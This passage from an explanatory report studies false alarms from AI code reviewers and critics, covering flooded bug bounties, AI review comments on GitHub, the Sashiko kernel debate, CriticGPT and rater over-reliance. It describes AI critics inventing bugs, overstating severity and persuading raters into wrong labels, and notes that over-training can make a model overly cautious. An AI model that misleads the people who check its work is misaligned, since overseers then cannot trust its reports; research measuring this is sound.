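An overseer who ignored the scanner would have taken a bigger risk. A few weeks earlier, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used it to find a memory error in HTTP/2 uploads that could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated "high", and the team moved its next release up to October 14 to fix it. If the maintainers had learned in 2025 to discard every report that came from an AI, they could have missed this flaw.

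### Google closes a bounty

Google's experience in the same months was much less encouraging. It runs a bug bounty for the open-source software it releases, including the programming language Go. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google began to demand stronger proof in March 2026 because many AI-generated reports included hallucinations about how to trigger a flaw. But on October 1 the company stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the program, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026) adds in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google promised an update in early 2027.

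Google's statement is hard to compare with Stenberg's figures because it includes no numbers, and "not valid" may cover real bugs with no security impact as well as invented ones. By that standard, 40 of the 45 findings that OSS Scanner sent to curl would also be invalid, even though 36 of them were real bugs.

### Whether anyone dismissed a true report

The equivalent of the cry-wolf effect here would be a maintainer rejecting a genuine flaw because they assumed it was more slop. Stenberg names this risk in his February slides but gives no example.

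News stories in August 2026 described a macOS flaw that had gone unreported to Apple. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* blamed an inbox full of AI slop. In June, Apple had limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, reached the limit after finding more than 50 possible flaws in three weeks with ChatGPT's help. It then couldn't submit the macOS flaw, which was in Screen Sharing, a feature for controlling a Mac remotely.

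No one at Apple had read and rejected this report. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple later contacted Bynario, investigated the flaw and credited the company's founder. Apple released a fix on July 27, according to TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (2026), which gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The limit dates from June, so it can't have delayed the report by more than two months. The $200,000 was the founder's upper estimate of what the flaw would sell for on the black market.

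The harm was a delay, caused by a rule that Apple adopted to cope with bad reports. The rule blocked a true report without anyone judging it. Google's freeze also turns away researchers who have found real flaws, as did curl's month off, although by then the reports that had exhausted the curl team were mostly good.

At curl, one reporter formally objected to a rejection. In December 2025, at the height of the flood, the team received a report that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a website whose name began with a dot. The maintainers fixed the bug but declined to list it as a vulnerability, because an attack would need a long series of unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *a CVE dispute*. The maintainers had clearly taken the report seriously,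 even though most of the reports they received that month were worthless.

None of these cases shows an overseer dismissing a true report as false, but such mistakes could have gone unnoticed. A wrongly dismissed flaw may stay hidden until someone else finds it, and a reporter who is not heard may give up. In the documented cases, overseers responded to false reports by restricting who could send them, and the true reports affected were ones that nobody got to read.

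### Money and model error

The curl figures reflect which reports people chose to send, many of them hoping to be paid, so they are not false-alarm rates for AI models. If a report costs $1 to produce and a confirmed flaw pays $500, a reporter profits on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1 in 500. At that break-even point, the team loses hours on each of 499 false reports for every real flaw. With rewards like these, most of the reports sent in from even a fairly accurate model can be false, because reporters have little reason to hold back its weakest guesses.

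Some evidence points to money as the main cause. Reports fell when curl stopped paying. In September 2026, Google was still paying and still receiving mostly invalid submissions, even though much better models were available than a year earlier.

Other evidence points to the models. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports but had no comparable surge in 2025, according to HackerOne's figures. When someone asked why report quality at curl had improved so suddenly, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His reply leaves out that curl had ended its bounty only weeks earlier. But reports also improved at many other projects, so better tools are probably part of the explanation.

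Stenberg noted in 2025 that many reporters also seemed to believe they were helping, so removing the reward would not have stopped all of them. To separate the two causes, curl would have to start paying again and see whether the invented reports came back.

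## AI review comments that software developers ignore or obey

Most of curl's false reports came from strangers, but many software teams choose to use an AI critic in their daily work. A developer who wants to change a project's code opens a pull request, a web page that shows the proposed change and lets others comment before anyone merges it. An AI reviewer can comment there too, usually on a particular line. The developer may then change the code, argue or do nothing. In open-source projects these exchanges are public, so researchers can count how often developers respond in each way.

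### What it means to resolve a comment

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left on pull requests in 341 Python projects.

| Reviewer | Resolution rate | Resolved comments |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 33,265 of 45,668 |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 4,554 of 6,778 |
| Codex | 54.8% | 1,242 of 2,267 |

In these rates, a comment counts as resolved when someone on the project marks its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Developers may do this after fixing the code, after deciding the comment is wrong, or just to tidy the page. Some fix the problem and leave the thread open. The resolution rate therefore doesn't measure uptake, the share of critiques that people act on, or how many comments were correct.

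Copilot's lead may be partly due to the kinds of comments it makes. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex alleged that the code didn't work properly, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, and such comments often take little work to accept. By a slightly broader measure, which includes comments that developers said they had dealt with, developers acted on about 74% of comments about maintainability and 67% of comments about functional problems.

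Cynthia and colleagues collected their data in early 2026 but say that they included only pull requests opened by December 2023. That date must be a mistake, because they quote discussions from 2025 and wanted to cover an agent that launched in December 2024. The comments probably date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and so come from weaker models than developers use now.

### Why comments stay open

Developers left 15,652 of the comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of these (7%) received a reply. For the rest, there is no record of whether anyone read the comment or why they didn't act on it.

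To learn more, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions in which the pull request's author had replied. They sorted them by the developer's response:

| Response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 114 |
| Said the code was that way by design | 112 |
| Said the comment was incorrect | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Wanted more discussion | 36 |
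| Passed the work to an AI agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| Called the problem an acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| Pointed out that the code already handled the problem | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as having little value | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

The 67 incorrect comments, 14% of the total, are false critiques in the strict sense. The 12 comments about problems the code already handled arguably count too, as do 37 of the 112 comments about deliberate designs, because in those 37 the reviewer flagged behavior the developer wanted. Together, these 116 comments make up about a quarter of the discussions.

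The other 75 comments about deliberate designs are harder to classify. In one, the reviewer suggested a different way of logging a program's activity, and the developer replied that the purpose was to send the logs to a particular stream. The suggestion might have been sensible in another project. Often the only evidence against such a comment is the developer's word, and developers can be wrong about their own code.

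These 470 discussions probably aren't typical of the unresolved comments. Replying takes effort, so a developer is more likely to reply to a serious claim than to a nitpick. Only 11 replies dismissed a comment as having little value, but many of the comments that got no reply may have been trivial.

Knowledge of the project also seems to matter. The more experienced developers defended the code as deliberate in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for the less experienced. Less experienced developers may not know why the code looks odd, and so may be more likely to follow a suggestion that experienced developers would reject. The two groups may also have received different kinds of comment.

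### Noisy bots at a large company

Developers who learn to ignore a noisy reviewer may also ignore its correct comments. Researchers who study alarms describe this as a loss of compliance. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. One interviewee said that the first versions of the company's review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it".

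In the survey, only 4% of respondents said that they mostly ignored AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed, while 89% said that they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Yet 45% said that, at least half the time, the author of the code did not engage with the AI's comments. These answers are compatible because the first two describe reviewers and the third describes authors. A reviewer has set time aside to look for problems, whereas an author usually wants to get the change merged. People may also judge their own diligence more generously than their colleagues'.

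Many respondents had reason to be wary. Nitpicks appeared at least half the time for 42% of them, inaccurate comments for 35%, and AI feedback that was difficult or slow to verify for 28%. These are percentages of developers, not comments, so they don't measure the precision of the company's AI reviewers.

Some developers responded by having a person screen the bot's comments before the author saw them. One interviewee had let a review bot post its comments automatically, but colleagues complained that it was far too wordy, so the interviewee now runs it privately and sifts through its feedback. Of the survey respondents who described how they used AI for review, 46% said they generated comments and posted only a selection, while 23% let the AI post automatically. Selecting comments protects authors from false ones, but the reviewer then has to do the checking.

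Despite these complaints, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. But those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review, which would hide any time it saves.

### Growing approval of AI-written code

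*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents in the first half of 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. These people were reviewing AI-written code, not responding to AI comments, so the study is not evidence that developers tire of such comments.

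The study looked at people reviewing an AI's code and did not measure whether they ignore an AI's warnings. A rising approval rate could mean that reviewers had become careless, that they had learned which changes were safe, or that the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out better code, because they had no data on defects found after merging.

Some of their other results help distinguish between these explanations. Reviewers' comments did not become shorter, less specific or less constructive, which is some evidence against fatigue. Approval of human-written code in overlapping projects showed no clear trend over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become lenient about everything. The rise was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which is slight evidence against better models as the cause. But this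 is a weak test because people gain experience as time passes, and someone who works with an agent for months may also learn to give it better instructions.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both findings can be true, since more changes may get a review while each reviewer becomes more willing to approve. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some trends in their data reverse depending on whether the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as an independent reviewer.

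### Sashiko and the comments that developers obey

A developer who acts on a false comment may do more harm than one who ignores it. This worry came up in the spring of 2026, when Linux kernel developers argued about Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews proposed kernel changes. Daroc Alden covered the dispute in "The role of LLMs in patch review" for LWN, a Linux news site, and readers continued the debate in the comments.

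According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory step for changes to the kernel's memory management. Lorenzo Stoakes and others objected that it was too noisy and added to the work of already overloaded maintainers. Morton pointed out that about 60% of its reviews identified bugs. Stoakes replied that this figure was per review, so the share of correct comments had to be lower. For example, if every review contained three comments and 60% of reviews contained exactly one correct comment, only one comment in five would be correct.

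Sashiko can find bugs that people miss. *False positive identification rate*, an LWN reader comment by Paf (2026), describes a test in which Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in changes that human reviewers had let through and that later needed a fix.

Another reader, iabervon, answered that the test covered only one side of the question. A developer who believes a convincing false comment may change correct code and add a bug. If a reviewer catches half of the existing bugs but causes developers to add twice as many, the code gets worse. People usually assume instead that developers fix the real bugs a reviewer reports and ignore the false reports, so that false comments only waste time.

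How likely is this? Suppose a share *p* of comments are correct, developers fix a share *u* of the bugs in those comments, and a share *d* of the false comments lead someone to add a bug. The reviewer removes more bugs than it causes as long as

*pu* > (1 − *p*)*d*.

If one comment in five is correct and developers fix 90% of the bugs that correct comments report, the reviewer does net harm only if more than 22% of false comments cause a new bug, which seems unlikely. If only one comment in twenty is correct, the threshold falls to about 5%, which is easier to imagine. This calculation also treats all bugs as equally bad, but a bug that a false comment introduces into working code could be worse than one that a correct comment removes.

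Paf called the worry fair in theory but overblown. In Paf's experience, Sashiko had never been wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and its worse comments were ones that expressed doubt. Neither reader had measured how often false comments lead to new bugs.

One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described AI comments that make no sense but look reasonable, so people "go ahead and change the code" and introduce problems. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often this happens.

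A review comment can mislead a developer even when it identifies a real mistake. In *Neat*, another LWN comment, calvinowens (2026) recounts that Sashiko found a real mistake but proposed confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me". Jin and Chen's tests on short Python programs, discussed earlier, found a similar weakness in five older models. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations usually described the symptom well, such as returning the wrong result, but identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs. GPT-4o judged these matches using broad categories such as "missing logic", so some mismatches may be disagreements about labels.

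Some kernel developers thought that even false comments could be useful. calvinowens often learned something by working out why they were wrong, though someone in a hurry might not appreciate this. Another reader, pbonzini, described a case where Sashiko flagged a problem that was impossible in the current code but could arise after a later change, which suggested adding a note for future developers. Developers only get these benefits if they have the time and knowledge to see that the comment is false.

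### Asking for a fix makes models reject more correct code

Developers are more likely to act on comments that come with a fix. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, they acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code, which GitHub lets them apply directly, and on 64.6% of the others. Of the features the team tested, replacement code was the best predictor of whether developers would act. A comment's clarity and relevance made almost no difference.

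But asking a model for a fix can make its verdict worse, as GPT-4o's results showed earlier. Jin and Chen gave the five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked for a verdict alone, for a verdict and an explanation, or for a verdict, an explanation and a fix if the program was wrong. They then tested a filter meant to remove mistaken rejections. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks:

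| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Before filter (new run) | After filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 30.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 43.5% |

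Asking the models to explain their verdicts had no consistent effect, roughly doubling GPT-4o's false-alarm rate but lowering Mistral's. Asking for a fix as well made every model reject more correct programs than asking for a verdict alone, on all three sets of tasks. A request for a fix may suggest that something needs fixing. These rates are too high to apply to current models, some of which reject very few correct designs in Mahmud's circuit tests, but developers of newer reviewers would do well to check for the same effect.

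The filter makes use of the proposed fix. When a model rejects a program and offers a new version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix would have broken the program, and the filter accepts the original.
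- If the original fails and the fix passes, the model was right, and the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be asking for too much. The filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

In the earlier example of the invented loop bug, the filter would run both versions of the code and discard the critique because the new version crashes. No one would have to judge whether the critic's explanation was convincing.

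The filter cut the five models' average false-alarm rate from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, another set of tasks. It also let through slightly more programs with bugs. GPT-4o, for example, accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs before the filter and 1.8% of them afterwards.

The experiment probably overstates how well the filter works, because the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests. A team with tests that good could run them on the original program and would have little need for the model's opinion. In ordinary code review, the change has often passed the existing tests already, and reviewers need to find any problems those tests missed. The filter then depends on the extra tests, which a model writes and which can contain false requirements. This may be one reason GPT-4o still rejected 40% of the correct MBPP programs after filtering.

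Running code can still help a reviewer discard bad comments before a developer sees them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and execute code. AI reviewers don't often run code on their own initiative. In the tests in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best model executed code in fewer than 10% of its steps.

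### When a comment is worth making

A team can also reduce false comments by making the reviewer more selective. Makers of bug-finding software learned to do this long before language models. In *Everyone insane or what?* (pm215, 2026), an LWN reader summarizes advice from the creators of Coverity, a tool that looks for bugs without running the program. They considered a false-report rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. When they had to choose, they preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. They also found that the first few reports mattered most, because users who saw bad ones dismissed the whole tool.

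OpenAI made a similar choice for the reviewer in Codex, its coding system. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer however many bugs it can find, so they accepted what they call modestly reduced recall in return for more reliable comments. Their rule is that the expected benefit of a comment should exceed its expected cost. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves when it is correct, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the further damage when it is a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

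*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0.

Solving for *p* gives the confidence that the reviewer needs:

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

This rule would be the same as the earlier one for when to respond to an alarm if checking took no time. Suppose a developer takes 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false one wastes another 20 minutes. For a bug that would take an hour to deal with later, the reviewer should be at least 38% sure before commenting. A typo whose correction saves five minutes is not worth a comment at any level of confidence, because checking the comment takes longer than the correction saves. The rule therefore excludes many true nitpicks.

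OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, a model trained to review code. OpenAI had experienced engineers grade review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and they judged fewer of GPT-5-Codex's comments incorrect or unimportant than GPT-5's. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, found in its own comparison that GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5 and that a larger share of them were correct.

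Comments from the deployed Codex reviewer led the author to change the code 52.7% of the time, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The figure was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex. Over 80% of the reactions users left on its comments were positive. Copilot's 72.9% counts closed threads, a looser measure than code changes, so the Codex figure is not necessarily worse. The 52.7% does not measure the reviewer's precision, since an author can ignore a true comment or obey a false one. Authors often had Codex make the change for them, and some may not have examined the comment closely first.

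OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the automated checks it uses when training models to write code than from the reviewer that people use. No developer has to read the output of these checks, so it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible. However, Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a check may become overly cautious. They therefore treat the reviewer that people use as a separate training task.

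### Whether a selective reviewer misses severe bugs

One objection to tuning a reviewer to avoid false alarms is that it will not report the rare bug that matters most. Severe bugs can be subtle, and the reviewer may have little confidence that it has found one.

The rule doesn't require silence in such cases. If a bug would waste 100 hours and checking takes as long as before, the reviewer should report it even when it is only 0.5% sure. The objection applies to a reviewer that uses the same confidence threshold for every kind of bug.

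In practice, though, developers would stop reading such reports, because at 0.5% they would go through about 199 false warnings for each real bug. The calculation also leaves out the cry-wolf effect. Including that loss of trust raises the confidence the reviewer needs before reporting even a severe bug.

Recall alone doesn't determine how many severe bugs get fixed. If a reviewer flags 80% of severe bugs but developers act on only half of its correct comments, 40% get fixed. If a more selective reviewer flags 60% and developers act on 90%, 54% get fixed. The benefit of selectivity depends on how much the noise was making developers overlook correct comments. Where developers already check nearly every comment, as most respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues said they did, a more selective reviewer helps less and could miss real bugs.

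The direct evidence is limited but mildly reassuring. In CodeRabbit's test of 25 difficult cases, GPT-5-Codex passed 64% and GPT-5 passed 60%, even though GPT-5-Codex made far fewer comments. The difference is one case, so the test can only rule out a large drop in the pass rate from commenting less.

Yang and colleagues ran a much bigger test, with 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The AI reviewers ranked their findings by severity, and only the top five counted. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. It caught 79.6% of those that people had noticed before merging, but only 64.2% of those they had noticed afterward. Severe bugs were easier to catch than minor ones, so the five-comment limit did not disproportionately exclude the most serious problems. Reviewers did much worse on a company's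 private code, where they more often needed to know about other parts of the project. The test did not count false comments, so it can't show how many more bugs each reviewer would miss if it were more selective.

More comments don't necessarily help people find severe bugs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems than they did without the reviews, but no more severe ones, and they saved no time.

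When an AI reviewer comments rarely and is usually right, the risk is instead that developers take a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and 46% of respondents in the survey by Newman and colleagues worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Tuning for precision protects what alarm research calls compliance (acting on a warning), but it lowers recall, so developers have less reason for reliance (trusting the absence of a warning) just when they may be most inclined to it.

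OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms through written instructions for a whole project or part of it. A team could ask for every plausible bug in the code that handles passwords and only near-certain bugs elsewhere. Developers would still receive false alarms about the password code, but they would know why, and there would be few enough to check.

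## CriticGPT and the raters who were shown invented bugs

A false review comment may lead a developer to spoil one program, but a rater who believes it produces a wrong label, and a company may then train a model on that label. OpenAI had to consider this problem early because it wanted AI critics to help its raters find flaws they were missing. In 2024 it described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the study is still useful because OpenAI counted invented bugs and considered how many raters should have to tolerate.

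### Critiques that made raters harsher

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked OpenAI's raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries and to grade each summary from 1 to 7 (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them by clicking a button.

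Raters with critiques found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for raters without them, and the average grade fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

Harsher grades are an improvement only if the critiques are right. The model had to criticize every summary, even a perfect one, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. To get around this, they had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. The writers then checked whether raters had found the flaw and whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

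Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted raters. But assisted raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, calculated from the published averages. Every summary in this check was flawed by design, so it can't show what raters did when they read eight critiques of a sound summary.

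Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to choose the better of two outputs, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the reference. Human-written critiques made a single rater's choices more accurate, but model-written critiques helped so little that the difference could have been due to chance. The team then moved on to the easier task of listing flaws.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

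*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

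The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they marked whether each critique:

- caught the inserted bug
- covered all the clear and severe problems
- contained at least one nitpick
- contained at least one "fake problem", the form's name for an invented bug.

The raters also rated each critique overall, with instructions to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT write critiques that scored well.

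An invented bug therefore lowered a critique's score only if the contractor noticed it. Contractors knew where the inserted bug was but had no answer key for the critic's other claims. They agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than about whether it had invented one. This training could easily have taught the critic to invent bugs that contractors wouldn't recognize as false, but it made the critic more cautious overall. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques, although it could also be less thorough.

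In one published example, a contractor had to judge CriticGPT's comments on code written for a request to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which the request had not ruled out. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other objections to this code. A contractor who had confirmed the first comment might well have trusted the rest.

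### The contractor, the critic and the two together

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on code with inserted bugs and on code with natural bugs that a rater had already caught. On the natural bugs, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques written by a contractor with CriticGPT's help to those written without it 60% of the time.

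Contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs but often overlooked severe problems, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each task and could run the code. CriticGPT alone was much more thorough and invented many more bugs. In the combined condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's comments. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, but more than contractors produced alone.

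The contractors removed some of the invented bugs but left others in, which is fairly direct evidence that experienced people with time to check can miss a critic's mistakes. The median contractor reported five years of Python experience. The size of the effect is uncertain because contractors often disagreed about which bugs were invented.

All the code in these two tests contained a known bug, so the study gives no false-alarm rate and can't show how often contractors marked down code that was fine.

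Another test used answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, OpenAI showed a contractor the critique and asked them to review the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

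McAleese and colleagues treat the 24% as errors that CriticGPT found. Many probably were, since raters do overlook things. But the contractor who confirmed each problem had just read an argument for it, and nobody checked the verdicts against an independent answer. The 24% also came from a different group of answers, which included only those CriticGPT had objected to. The gap between 6% and 24% could therefore combine real errors, persuasion and differences between the two groups of answers.

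OpenAI also ran a test that could distinguish real help from persuasion. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect the bugs were too hard for the critic, which was an early version without the search procedure described next.

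### A search that trades thoroughness against invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented one. They wanted to adjust this balance without retraining the critic, so they developed a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation from the code. This forces the critic to pick out a passage and object to it. The critic writes four versions.
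2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the signal that ended each of these critiques, along with the last paragraph if it quotes no code. It adds the marker again, and the critic writes four continuations of each critique, which must object to something further.
4. The program repeats the scoring and extending until it has done four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28.
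5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages.

The number *λ* controls the trade-off. Suppose a short critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while a long one quotes five and scores 0.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the program picks the short critique. If *λ* is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the long one.

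OpenAI tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five quoted passages. The settings that quoted more passages caught more of the severe problems but also produced more spurious claims. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than any of these settings, making fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone would have at the same level of thoroughness.

But McAleese and colleagues wrote that "we do not currently know what balance is optimal" for improving raters' performance. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which it considered too expensive. The researchers instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but warned that this could be wrong if critics introduced consistent new biases into the labels.

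Later work answers parts of the question. OpenAI chose to favor precision in the Codex reviewer, but that reviewer serves developers, who can ignore a comment without affecting anyone's training data. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) deliberately corrupted critiques used for training (see the section on a captioning model). The experiments below measure how people respond to wrong AI judgments, but none trained a model on people's responses at different critic settings, the comparison OpenAI had wanted.

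### How often people believe a wrong verdict

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters given a persuasive explanation with an answer might always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at the same company in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of the assistant's work or none of it.

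The table shows how often raters were right about the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant's own verdict was right for about 60% of them.

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

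The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. It implies that the AI's reasoning and wrong verdicts turned roughly a quarter of raters' correct judgments into mistakes, even though the raters were warned that the AI could be wrong. These mistakes include approving inaccurate sentences as well as rejecting accurate ones, so the figure doesn't only measure belief in false critiques.

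Raters who saw only search results and quotations, with no conclusion to adopt, did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. A code critic could similarly give the rater an input on which the program fails, instead of an argument that it would fail.

Showing the AI's confidence alongside its reasoning and verdict did not stop raters from relying too much on the AI, and a bonus for accurate ratings made no significant difference. With practice, the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round of the study to 82.7% in the third. But by the third round, the quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were alone.

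Another possible remedy is to show people arguments for both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Jain and colleagues got a similar result. Their raters did not over-rely on the AI when it argued both for and against a sentence, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. The raters may have ignored the long pair of arguments.

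Online research does not always protect people either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the model's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the AI's correctness most directly. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the early conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

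When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistants to trust. A consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. People tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start and stopped only when they saw that it was wrong.

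This was advice about an answer, not criticism of someone's work, and the questions were hard for people. But raters are more like the group without feedback. A company asks for a rater's judgment because it has no answer key, so it usually can't tell the rater which critiques were false.

Raters who read the same critique may make the same mistake. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people who had read one AI critique of a machine learning paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove very little, but the researchers also raise the concern that AI critiques anchor people's judgments. If they do, averaging several raters' scores will not remove the error.

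### Scientists who judged AI criticisms

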